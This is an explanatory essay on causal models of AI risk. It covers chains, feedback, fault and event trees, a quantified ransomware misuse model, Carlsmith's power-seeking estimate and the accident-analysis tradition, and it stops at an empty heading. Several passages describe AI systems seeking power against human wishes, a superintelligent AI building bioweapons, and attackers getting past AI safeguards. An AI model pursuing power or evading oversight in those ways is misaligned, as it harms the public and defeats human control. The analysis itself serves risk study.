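# Linear and nonlinear causal models of technological risk from AI

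## What makes a causal model of risk linear or nonlinear

A causal model of risk describes how a hazard (a source of possible damage) turns into a harm (the damage that occurs). For artificial intelligence, the hazard might be a language model that can write working attack code, and the harm a hospital losing its patient records. Several steps connect the two. Somebody gains access to the language model, picks the hospital as a target and breaks in, and the hospital has no backup. An analyst may draw these steps as boxes and arrows, write them as equations, or leave them unstated. The safety engineer Leveson observed in *Safety III* (2020) that most people who work on accidents have such a causal model without being aware of it. The model determines where they look for causes and what they try to fix.

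Writers on AI risk often sort causal models into linear and nonlinear ones, usually to argue that the linear ones miss something. What the linear models miss depends on what the writer means by "linear". For example, in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) criticises AI regulation for assuming linear causality. Paz uses the term to cover the beliefs that effects scale with causes, that causal pathways stay stable, and that firms will not change their behaviour in response to the rules. A regulator could hold any one of these beliefs and reject the other two.

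### Three meanings of "linear"

In mathematics, linearity means that the effect is proportional to the cause, so doubling the cause doubles the effect. A graph of one against the other is a straight line.

Safety engineers usually use "linear" in a different sense. For Leveson, causality is linear when it runs in one direction, so that event A causes effect B but B does not affect A. A linear model is then a chain of events, and her example is a pressure tank that explodes. Moisture corrodes the tank wall and weakens the metal. The tank ruptures only when the metal is weak and the operating pressure is too high, and fragments then hit people or equipment. Leveson still counts this sequence as linear, because a chain may contain ANDs and ORs as long as no later event affects an earlier one.

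The remaining meaning concerns how far back from the harm the analyst looks. The proximate cause is the one nearest to the harm, such as the last faulty component or the last person to act. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) complained that discussions of AI accidents and misuse tend to stop there, and they called their wider alternative a structural perspective. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, remarks that people often describe nonlinear risks as structural, which links Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint to linearity.

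In *Mind and Nature*, the anthropologist Bateson used separate words for two of these ideas. He used "linear" for a straight line on a graph, with "nonlinear" as its opposite, and "lineal" for a series of causes that does not return to its starting point, with "recursive" as its opposite. This distinction would have helped later writers avoid confusion, because a model can easily have one property without the other.

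The equation for steady growth is dx/dt = kx, where x is a quantity such as a bank balance, dx/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k is the interest rate. Mathematicians call this equation linear because the speed is proportional to the balance. It also describes a feedback loop, since interest is added to the balance and the larger balance earns more interest. The solution is x(t) = x₀eᵏᵗ, where x₀ is the opening deposit and e is about 2.718, and it grows exponentially. At 5 per cent a year, compounded continuously, 100 dollars becomes about 739 dollars after 40 years. Doubling the deposit doubles the result to about 1,478 dollars, but doubling the interest rate turns the original 100 dollars into about 5,460. Whether the response is proportional therefore depends on which cause varies. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) lists the exponential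 rise in computing power for AI training under "nonlinear growth", which is fair if the growth is plotted against time, though the simplest equation for such growth is the linear one above.

A tree of failures that must coincide gives the opposite combination. Suppose an AI company screens dangerous requests with an automatic filter and then with a human reviewer, and each misses 1 request in 100, independently of the other. Both miss the same request 1 time in 10,000. If attackers improve, so that each layer misses 2 in 100, both miss 4 in 10,000. Each layer became twice as leaky and the rate of harm rose fourfold; with three layers it would have risen eightfold. Nothing here loops back. It is as much a chain as the exploding tank, and its response is still out of proportion. (If only the filter gets worse, the rate merely doubles, so again it matters what varies.)

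Whether a causal model is linear doesn't determine how much attention an analyst gives to the proximate cause. Leveson describes Bird and Loftus's five-step chain from 1976, in which lack of control by management permits personal and job factors that lead to substandard practices, which are the proximate cause of an accident and the resulting loss. The chain has no loops, but an analyst who uses it can still ignore the substandard practices and focus entirely on management. Someone who accepts that a system is full of loops can still blame the last person who touched the controls.

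Safety science, from which AI risk analysts borrow many of their methods, also uses the labels inconsistently. Toft (2012), in *Models of Causation*, sorts accident models into simple sequential linear, complex linear and complex nonlinear. *Safety causation models in complex sociotechnical systems* has a similar scheme and puts "systemic models" among the complex linear ones, whereas Leveson reserves "systemic" for models built on systems theory, which she offers as the alternative to linear causality. In AI-safety teaching, "linear" usually seems to refer to a chain of events. *Summary of ML Safety Course* covers models that stack layers of protection or place barriers on either side of a hazardous event, and criticizes them all for implicitly assuming linear causality.

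### Feedback, threshold, cascade and delay

Feedback means that an effect alters its own cause. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up the speaker's sound, which is amplified and picked up again until the system squeals. This is a reinforcing loop. A balancing loop counters a change, as when a thermostat switches the heating off in a warm room. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes feedback loops only as amplifiers, which omits balancing loops. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more careful, and adds that reinforcing effects may stay bounded and that analysts have to establish the direction and strength of a loop for the system in question. A model with feedback is not linear in the sense of a one-way chain of causes, but its effects can still be proportional to their causes, as in the bank balance example.

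Effects do not travel into the past, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* specifies that a loop in its notation stands for processes that interact over time, not a literal return to an earlier event. Modeled instant by instant, the squealing microphone is a chain in which each sound causes a louder one a moment later. The loop appears when the analyst draws "sound in the room" as a single box. Whether a model has a loop therefore depends partly on how finely it divides time, and a chain with only a few boxes may have left out all the later rounds of feedback.

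A threshold is a value of a cause at which the effect changes abruptly. Cooling a water pipe from 10°C to 5°C has little effect, but cooling it by the same amount from 1°C to -4°C can freeze the water and burst the pipe. This violates only proportional response, because the cold still comes before the ice and the ice before the burst. Leveson's tank also has a threshold, which is the pressure at which its weakened wall fails.

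In a cascade, the failure of one system makes the failure of others more likely. For example, a late train occupies a platform, so the next train waits outside the station, its passengers miss their connections, and its crew arrives late for another service. The effects are usually out of proportion to the initial fault, and a five-minute fault can delay hundreds of people by an hour each. The proximate cause is also a poor guide to how the cascade began, because the driver of the last delayed train knows nothing about the first. A cascade that runs in one direction is still a causal chain, but it stops being one when later failures worsen earlier ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives the example of a communications failure that hampers emergency coordination, which delays repairs, which prolongs the communications failure.

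Delay is the time between a cause and its effect. When someone turns up the hot tap in an old shower, the warmer water arrives some seconds later. Twice the turn still gives roughly twice the warming, and the water does not affect the tap, so a model with a pure delay can still be linear in both the proportional and the chain sense. But delay makes it misleading to look only at the proximate cause, because whatever happened just before the harm may have had little to do with it. Delay causes more trouble when combined with feedback, as when a bather feels no change, turns the tap further and gets scalded. With AI, the worry is mostly about slow accumulation. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that a focus on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents can overlook harms that build up through widespread daily use. It is a position paper that reasons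 from a comparison with social media, and it proposes mechanisms to investigate without assuming that repeated use of AI does harm.

### Linearity as a dimension of catastrophic risk

Chin makes linearity one of seven dimensions along which catastrophic AI risks differ. The others are intent (deliberate or not), competency (whether harm comes from a model's capabilities or its failures), entity (human, AI or a combination), polarity (one agent or several), reach (whether harm extends beyond those involved) and order (a direct effect or a consequence of one). Chin does not formally define a linear pathway, but describes nonlinear ones more fully, starting from sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that small failures in complex, tightly coupled systems can combine into a catastrophe. Chin then lists features of systems where nonlinear pathways are likely, namely feedback loops, cascades, unpredictable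 scaling and tail risks (rare but extreme outcomes), and gives the example of a global supply chain in which a minor disruption sets off a combination of loops, cascades and disproportionate collapse.

The paper then identifies a hazard for each of six risks, along with an event that turns the hazard into harm, and classifies each risk on every dimension. It classifies four of the risks as linear and two as nonlinear.

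| Risk | Hazard | Event | Chin's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | AI model with the relevant capabilities | Release of an agent | Linear |
| Cyber offence | AI model with offensive cyber capabilities | Cyber attack | Linear |
| Sudden loss of control | Superintelligent AI | AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Linear |
| Environmental risk | Energy-intensive data centres | Growing use of carbon-intensive energy | Linear |
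| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Nonlinear |
| Geopolitical risk | Destabilised geopolitical environment | Almost any trigger | Nonlinear |

Chin's recommendations differ for linear and nonlinear risks, so an analyst who mislabels a risk may choose the wrong method. Chin recommends traditional risk management for linear risks. For nonlinear risks, he recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in how the parts of a system control one another, along with policy that takes a structural approach and regulation aimed at the constraints and dependencies that prevent harm.

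Labeling a whole causal model linear or nonlinear is too coarse, as the biological case shows. In Chin's pathway, somebody uses a biological design tool, a kind of AI software, to design, produce and release an agent, and people fall ill. The steps up to the release form a chain. The paper's historical precedent is the American anthrax attack of 2001, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so the number of victims depends roughly on how many people the spores reach, and "linear" describes it well enough. With a contagious agent, infections cause more infections, which creates a feedback loop. If each case infects two people, a single case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth generation. If each infects three, it leads to 59,049, so increasing the number of people each case infects by half multiplies the result by nearly 58.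 There is also a threshold at one, because the outbreak dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. The feedback loop and the threshold are both contained in a single arrow between the release of the agent and the mass injury.

The "linear" label fits sudden loss of control even less well. In Chin's description, an AI rapidly becomes superintelligent through a "fast takeoff" or recursive self-improvement, where a system improves its own capacity to improve itself. Recursive self-improvement is a reinforcing loop by definition. The pathway looks linear because it starts after the loop has produced a superintelligent AI. But Chin's main proposed safeguard applies before that point. Chin proposes that developers halt when models approach dangerous levels of automated research and development, and knowing when to halt requires a model of the loop.

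Chin labels two risks nonlinear, for different reasons. Geopolitical risk is nonlinear because minor, unexpected triggers can escalate quickly, making the effect disproportionate to its cause. Gradual loss of control is nonlinear because many AI systems become embedded in society and weaken it, although the pathway Chin describes (capable AI, wide use, lost jobs, people who cannot afford basic needs) runs in one direction. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective and that each pathway is only one scenario, with no probabilities attached. An analyst could apply the linear/nonlinear dimension to each causal link instead of to whole risks, asking whether the response is proportional, whether the effect feeds back into its cause, and how long the effect takes.

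### What a causal model is for

How much of that detail a model needs depends on its use. In *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, a survey for the Swedish nuclear regulator, Hollnagel and Speziali (2008) call accident investigation and risk assessment "two sides of the same coin" because both deal with the same events, one after they happen and the other before. Someone explaining a past harm has to recover only the path that events took. Even a system full of loops leaves a single history, which probably helps chain models look convincing in hindsight. According to the survey's list of questions for choosing a method, a simple chain may not be enough when a consequence is out of proportion to the event that started it.

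Forecasting a harm that may never occur requires considering the paths events might take and estimating how strong each causal link is, where any thresholds lie and how long the delays last.

Choosing an intervention is a different task because it requires a model that describes what changes when somebody acts. Paz says one purpose of causal analysis is to explore how alternative interventions might alter the path a system takes. In a chain, the obvious interventions are to remove an event or put a barrier after it. The owner of Leveson's tank, for example, can keep moisture out or put a screen around the tank to catch the fragments. In a loop, the owner of a system can also weaken the return path. A model can be good enough for choosing interventions long before it is good enough for the other tasks. Nineteenth-century engineers used relief valves to prevent steam boiler explosions before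 anyone properly understood thermodynamics.

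## Step-by-step chains from hazard to harm

Many quantitative models of risk use a definition from *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), by the engineers Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick. They argued that an analyst should describe a risk by answering three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Each set of answers is a triplet of scenario, likelihood and consequence, and the risk is the whole list of triplets. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common shortcut of multiplying likelihood by consequence, because it can give a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster the same score.

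A chain model represents a scenario as a sequence of steps, and the probabilities of those steps determine how likely the scenario is. Engineers have several ways of drawing these models.

### Event trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks

An event tree starts from one initiating event and branches forward wherever a later event might or might not happen. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches one for AI. It starts when a developer releases, without enough safeguards, a model that can create convincing phishing schemes, which trick people into handing over passwords. The tree first branches on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks. If someone does, it branches on whether existing defences detect the attacks, and if they don't, on whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure.

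The sketch has no numbers, so suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone adapts the model, a 20 per cent chance that the defences then miss the attack, and a 10 per cent chance that a missed attack reaches infrastructure. The tree ends in four outcomes.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability | Assumed damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody adapts the model | 0.5 | 50% | None |
| Defences detect the attack | 0.5 × 0.8 | 40% | $1 million |
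| Defences miss it, infrastructure survives | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 9% | $10 million |
| Attackers compromise infrastructure | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 1% | $5 billion |

Each row is one of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets. The average loss is $51.3 million, and $50 million of that comes from the last row, so the average depends almost entirely on the outcome the analyst probably knows least about.

In a fault tree, the analyst instead starts with the harm and works back through the events that could have produced it, joining them with AND gates (every event must occur) and OR gates (any one is enough). To adapt another example from Touzet and colleagues, suppose a disinformation campaign destabilises an election only if AI produces convincing fakes AND human overseers miss them AND the fakes reach persuadable voters. The fakes can reach voters through AI-driven targeting OR through a platform's recommendation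 algorithm. If these two routes are independent and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 of working, the chance that at least one works is 0.3 + 0.2 − (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.44. The subtraction avoids double-counting the cases in which both work.

Analysts also use fault trees to find minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that produce the harm. The election example has two, one for each route to the voters. Both include the fakes and the failure of oversight, so better oversight blocks both routes, while a ban on targeting blocks only one, because the recommendation algorithm can still bring the fakes to voters. Analysts often join the two kinds of tree in a "bow-tie" diagram, with causes to the left of a central event and consequences to the right.

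A Bayesian network is more flexible. It is a diagram of boxes and arrows in which each box has a table of probabilities, conditional on the boxes that point to it. One box can point to several others, so an analyst can represent a cause that several failures share. An analyst who learns something about one box can also recalculate the probabilities of the rest. The arrows cannot form a loop, so the network cannot show feedback directly, but analysts can represent feedback as a series of time steps.

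### Multiplying the steps

If a harm requires n steps, its probability is

P(harm) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where p₁ is the probability of the first step, p₂ is the probability of the second step if the first has happened, and so on. Each probability is conditional on all the steps before it. The formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent. It holds for any sequence of events, and the difficulty lies in finding the right conditional probabilities.

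Small disagreements about each step grow quickly when the probabilities are multiplied. If one analyst gives each of six steps a probability of 0.8 and another gives each step 0.9, their estimates of the probability of harm are 0.26 and 0.53, which differ by a factor of two.

Dependence between steps matters even more. In the previous section, an AI company's filter and human reviewer each missed 1 dangerous request in 100, and because they failed independently, both missed only 1 in 10,000. But suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a common cause, such as a request in a language that neither the filter nor the reviewer handles well. That cause defeats both safeguards in 0.1 × 0.01 of cases, or 1 in 1,000. Independent failures that happen to coincide add 0.009 × 0.009, or about 1 in 12,000. Together, the safeguards now miss roughly 1 dangerous request in 1,000, about ten times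 as many as when all failures were independent.

The formula still works if the analyst uses the reviewer's failure rate for requests the filter has already missed, which is about 11 per cent, instead of the reviewer's ordinary rate of 1 per cent. The rate is higher for these requests because the filter's failure is evidence that the common cause is present.

Common causes of failure also limit how much extra safeguards help. A third, independent safeguard with the same failure rate would reduce the company's missed requests to one in a million. If the same common cause also defeats the third safeguard, the rate stays at about 1 in 1,000, only about 7 per cent lower than with two safeguards. This matters for companies that use one AI model to check another, since the two may make the same errors.

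### Chains in AI risk assessment

Touzet and colleagues divide risk modeling into scenario building, which maps the causal steps from hazard to harm, and risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood and severity to those steps. They argue that neither is much use alone, because it takes scenarios to combine estimates into a full picture of the risk, and a decision-maker needs estimates to weigh one scenario against another. Most of the AI work they reviewed did only one of the two. For instance, developers measure what their models can do, but a capability score is only an input to a risk model and doesn't show who would use the capability, against whom, or what would stop them.

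They propose drawing the scenario first, as a fault tree or event tree, and then estimating the probabilities with a method that allows for dependence, such as a Bayesian network. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum had already used fault trees in 2017 to map routes to a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI, though without quantifying them. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) suggested that fault trees and event trees on their own might be too simplistic for catastrophic AI risks, which involve political and economic interactions as well as failed components. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still describes the application of established risk-analysis techniques to the most advanced AI as "comparatively limited".

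Part of the reason is that AI lacks the data that made these techniques work elsewhere. Probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent during the Apollo program, estimates the likelihood and severity of event sequences that could end in disaster. To assess a power grid, an engineer can list the generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that a neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates. It may also fail in ways the assessment left out, for example by meeting its objective in a way its designers did not foresee. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing AI to modeling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

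Their method therefore begins with "aspects" of the AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of a field and what its surroundings allow it to do. Assessors trace pathways forward from these aspects to harms in society, and backward from harms to aspects. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, roughly by order of magnitude, because precise probabilities would be spurious for events that have never happened. The likelihood formula is a short chain:

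P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if they misuse it)

Broad bands reflect an assessor's uncertainty, but multiplying them produces an even broader band. If an assessor can place each of the three factors only within a tenfold range, the product can lie anywhere in a thousandfold range.

Wisakanto and colleagues treat the spread of harm separately, by asking assessors to consider "propagation operators" that amplify or transform a risk as it spreads. According to the summary by Touzet and colleagues, these include accumulation, correlation, exploitation by adversaries, and diffusion through society. Several are nonlinear effects described in the previous section, applied here as modifiers to a chain. The three-factor formula has no term for them, so an assessor has to include any amplification in the probability of harm or the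 severity rating. Assessors can therefore use the method when nobody can write an equation for the spread, but two who agree on every step could still disagree about how far the harm goes.

### A worked model of ransomware

One of the most detailed attempts to put numbers on a chain for AI misuse comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of cyber attacks, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. All nine share one formula:

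expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The model calculates the probability of success from a chain of steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 objectives that attackers pursue, such as gaining initial access, moving through a network and extracting data. An attack succeeds only if every included step succeeds. When a step requires several techniques, the model multiplies their probabilities, and when any one technique is enough, it uses an OR gate.

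The model that Murray and colleagues describe most fully concerns ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. A gang of about ten people, with around $1 million in resources, breaks in through a flaw in an internet-facing application, copies the victim's data, encrypts the originals and demands about $100,000. To estimate how many such gangs would exist without AI, they started with about 700 groups that rent ransomware from larger criminal organisations. They assumed that roughly 200 had the right size and skill, that 40 per cent of those (80) attacked companies of this size, that 40 per cent of those (32) used both theft and encryption, and that 29 per cent of those (about 10) broke in through software flaws. The plausible range is 1 to 40 gangs. Each gang makes about 200 attempts a year (range 75 to 500).

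This derivation shows how easy it is to get a conditional probability wrong. The 40 per cent figure for theft plus encryption comes from statistics on ransomware attacks in general. But the paper also says that this double attack takes more skill, and that gangs at this level are more inclined to attempt it than weaker ones. The right figure for these gangs is therefore probably higher. At 80 per cent, the estimate would be about 19 gangs instead of 10, which is still well inside the stated range.

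Multiplying the best guesses gives 10 × 200 = 2,000 attempts a year, but this understates the average because both ranges extend much further above the best guess than below it. Murray and colleagues fit a curve to each range, for which the average equals (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the ends of the ranges are treated as the true limits, the averages are 13.5 gangs and 229 attempts each, or about 3,100 attempts a year. The actual model uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for every factor from its range and multiplies them, producing a spread of possible totals.

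To estimate the effect of AI in the small-company ransomware model, Murray and colleagues showed nine cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult hacking tasks from two benchmarks and asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve them. Each expert had to make 50 estimates. For the other eight risk models, the researchers used estimates from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they prompted to play five kinds of expert.

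In seven of the nine models, the best AI available in autumn 2025 raised the expected damage, and an AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks generally raised it further. No single factor explained the increase in every model. That is a reason to model the whole chain, because modest increases compound. If AI raises each of the four factors by 20 per cent, the damage roughly doubles.

The two exceptions were government espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where expected damage fell. These decreases may not be entirely due to AI. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, which is possible, and small reductions in several factors multiply into a large one. But the simulated experts also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, and trimming the upper end of a range lowers its average even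 if AI has no effect.

The simulated experts probably tended to underestimate the risk. On the one model where the researchers could compare them with human experts, their probabilities differed from the humans' by only 6 per cent on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' figures for the increase in total risk were much larger, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Comparisons within a model, such as which step AI helps most, deserve somewhat more trust than the totals.

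### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out the best-known long chain in AI safety, which involves no attackers. In it, Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that AI systems would seek power against human wishes and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. His argument concerns systems that can outperform the best humans at some important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people and the environment. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

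| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
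| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent.

The note gives a new total without new figures for the premises, so a reader can't tell which part of the argument changed. Small changes would have been enough, since raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15 per cent of its value (from 65 to 75, for example, or from 40 to 46) doubles the product. The difference between 5 and 10 per cent in an estimate of this kind is therefore not very informative. The premises are more informative, because somebody who finds the conclusion absurd can say whether they doubt that such AI is coming, that it would be hard to make safe, or that people would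 fail to stop it.

The estimate also covers only one route to disaster, so it is not an estimate of the total existential risk from AI. For example, it excludes a catastrophe caused by people who misuse AI.

### The multiple-stage objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a chain tends to produce estimates that are too low. He calls this error the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him at best a 50 per cent chance of surviving each one. Multiplied together, those figures gave Trump less than a 2 per cent chance of winning the nomination. He won it the next year.

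Yudkowsky blames three habits. People don't fully imagine that the earlier stages have already happened, so they underestimate the probability of the later stages. They are reluctant to say 95 or 99 per cent even when they should. They also overlook routes to the outcome that skip some stages.

Failing to update on success at earlier steps can greatly distort the estimated probability of a whole chain. Suppose an attack has six steps, half of all attackers are skilled, and a skilled attacker completes each step with probability 0.95, compared with 0.65 for an unskilled one. The average probability of completing the first step is 0.8, and an analyst who uses 0.8 for every step gets 26 per cent for the whole attack. The correct answer is about 41 per cent, because unskilled attackers tend to drop out early. Of those who reach the sixth step, 87 per cent are skilled, so the average probability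 of completing it is 0.91. Similarly, a candidate who has survived five stages of a primary election is probably stronger than a forecaster first thought.

Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented in 2021 that Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent was much too low. Carlsmith lists things that must all happen for humanity to lose control. In a later essay, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares argued instead that many things must all go right for humanity to keep control, and that failure at any one of them is enough for disaster. The choice of list can determine the result. An analyst who names six things that must go wrong, at 0.8 each, gets a 26 per cent chance of disaster. If the same analyst names six things that must go right, also at 0.8 each, the chance of safety is 26 per cent and the chance of disaster is 74 per cent. These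 results contradict each other, and an analyst can catch such a contradiction by building the chain in both directions and checking whether the chances of disaster and safety add up to 100 per cent.

Defenders of the method can reply that the multiplication is correct. If the result is too low, the analyst has chosen the wrong probabilities or omitted other routes to the harm, and a critic can point to the mistake. Estimating the overall probability directly is also prone to bias. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often rate a detailed story as more probable than one of its parts, although it can't be. Catastrophe scenarios tend to be detailed, and splitting them into steps shows how much has to happen before the harm occurs.

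An appendix to Carlsmith's paper also allows a partial test of the objection. In it he repeated the estimate with three premises instead of six, giving them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and the product was again about 5 per cent. If the number of stages had been lowering the estimate, the shorter chain should have produced a higher one. The test is weak, since Carlsmith already knew his first answer when he chose the new numbers. But Soares used the same three premises and gave them 85, 95 and 95 per cent, for a total of 77 per cent. Most of the gap between their estimates thus comes from their different views of how hard it is to build safe AI and to contain unsafe AI, not from multiplying probabilities.

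### What chains make easy and what they miss

That exchange also shows the main advantage of a chain. When one person's estimate is 5 per cent and another's is 77 per cent, they can compare the three numbers behind each estimate and argue about the one on which they differ most. An analyst can also update one number at a time. If police arrest half the ransomware gangs, the analyst changes only the number of attackers.

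Chains also help defenders choose interventions. In a product, halving any factor halves the result, so a defender can look for whichever factor is easiest to reduce, wherever it lies in the sequence. Murray and colleagues suggest, for example, that a later version of their model could multiply the total by the probability that attackers get past an AI developer's safeguards. They left this factor out because determined attackers could already get around the safeguards of even the leading models.

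A chain's most basic limit is that it covers only the pathway somebody thought to draw. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets out a sequence from a hazardous AI process to human extinction. It requires separate evidence for each transition and allows for events that enter the sequence halfway along. It also states that blocking one transition reduces the risk from that pathway, but other routes may remain open. Murray and colleagues face the same limit on a smaller scale. They narrowed each scenario to make its numbers more accurate, so their nine models cannot be added up to give the total cyber risk from AI.

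Dependence is harder to deal with because the calculation requires numbers that analysts seldom have. The same institutions often support several safeguards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats preventing a catastrophe and recovering from one as separate barriers, but a government that has failed at the first may be unable to attempt the second. Multiplying their ordinary failure rates would repeat the mistake with the filter and the reviewer.

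Finally, in a chain, later events cannot affect earlier ones. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an AI system that screens out phishing emails. A simple model treats the attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed, but an attacker who has failed 100 times has learned something by the 101st attempt. If every attempt has a 1 per cent chance, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. If the attacker learns enough to raise the chance per attempt to 2 per cent after the first 50, the overall chance is 78 per cent.

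Defenders also learn, but the ransomware model omits their response on the grounds that attackers probably adopt AI faster. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers in such a model can go out of date quickly as criminals, victims and police react to one another. Police disrupted LockBit, one of the largest ransomware operations, in February 2024. The gangs that used its software collected an average ransom of about $30,000 that year and about $5,000 in 2025, so a chain that still used the 2024 figure in 2025 would have overestimated the average ransom about sixfold.

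## Accident analysis, from the last cause to the surrounding system

An analyst can start a causal chain as far back from the harm as they like. In the 1930s, safety specialists usually started with a careless worker. Later specialists moved the starting point back to managers, regulators and markets, and some stopped using causal chains.

### Dominoes and Swiss cheese

In *Industrial Accident Prevention*, first published in 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, described an injury as the last of five falling dominoes. The first domino, a worker's ancestry and upbringing, produces a fault of character, such as recklessness. The fault leads to an unsafe act or a mechanical hazard, which causes an accident, which causes the injury. Heinrich advised employers to remove the middle domino, the unsafe act or hazard, because the row stops falling where there is a gap.

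From about 75,000 records, he concluded that unsafe acts caused 88 per cent of accidents and unsafe equipment or conditions only 10 per cent. But he gave each accident a single cause, so he had to choose between carelessness and a missing guard if a careless worker lost a finger in an unguarded machine. Many of the records also came from employers, who had a reason to blame the worker.

In the 1990s, the psychologist James Reason developed the "Swiss cheese" model, which traces accidents further back. It treats an organisation's defences as slices of cheese with holes in them, and harm occurs when the holes in every slice line up. Some holes are active failures, meaning mistakes by people in direct contact with the system, such as a nurse picking up the wrong drug. Others come from latent conditions, which designers or managers may have created years earlier, such as two drugs in nearly identical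 boxes. Dismissing the nurse would not change the boxes, so another nurse could make the same mistake.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, criticise the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random. The criticism is fair when an analyst multiplies the failure rates of the slices as if they were independent, which was the mistake with the filter and the reviewer in the previous section. It is less fair to Reason, because a single latent condition, such as a staffing cut, can weaken several defences at once. A bigger weakness is that the picture cannot show one defence affecting another. For example, pharmacists may check doses less carefully if they know that nurses check every one.

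### Normal accidents and drift

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways the operators did not plan and cannot easily see. Tight coupling means events follow one another quickly and with little slack, so operators have no time to work out what is happening. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but so loosely coupled that a problem in one department seldom disrupts the others. Perrow thought that nuclear power stations had both properties, and that extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding more interactions.

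His main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and the operators acted on a mistaken understanding of the reactor's condition.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected, in articles of 1999 and 2001, that Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling. A supporter of the theory can call any system complex and tightly coupled after an accident, and if a plant runs safely for decades, can say that its accident has not happened yet. Hopkins also doubted that the theory explained Three Mile Island. A similar valve had stuck open at another American plant 18 months earlier, and the operators there had made a similar mistake, but nobody passed on the warning. That was an ordinary management failure, which managers can fix. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026),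 in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, offer a reading they consider compatible with Perrow's, pointing out that staff at Three Mile Island had handled minor faults for years with improvised fixes that they did not systematically report.

In a 1997 paper, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued that organisations get into this state because pressure to cut costs and the natural wish to save effort push people towards the boundary of safe operation. Each step is small and works well at the time, and nobody can see exactly where the boundary lies. One of his examples was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open. People in different offices had made decisions about the ship's design, cargo and timetable, and each decision looked sensible to the person who made it.

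Rasmussen's AcciMap puts such decisions in one diagram. The analyst draws the physical events at the bottom and the staff, company managers, regulators and government on successive levels above, then adds arrows to show how decisions on one level shaped conditions on another. An AcciMap can show that several unrelated decisions contributed to the same accident, but it is still mostly a map of one past event, read from causes to effects.

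### STAMP and STPA

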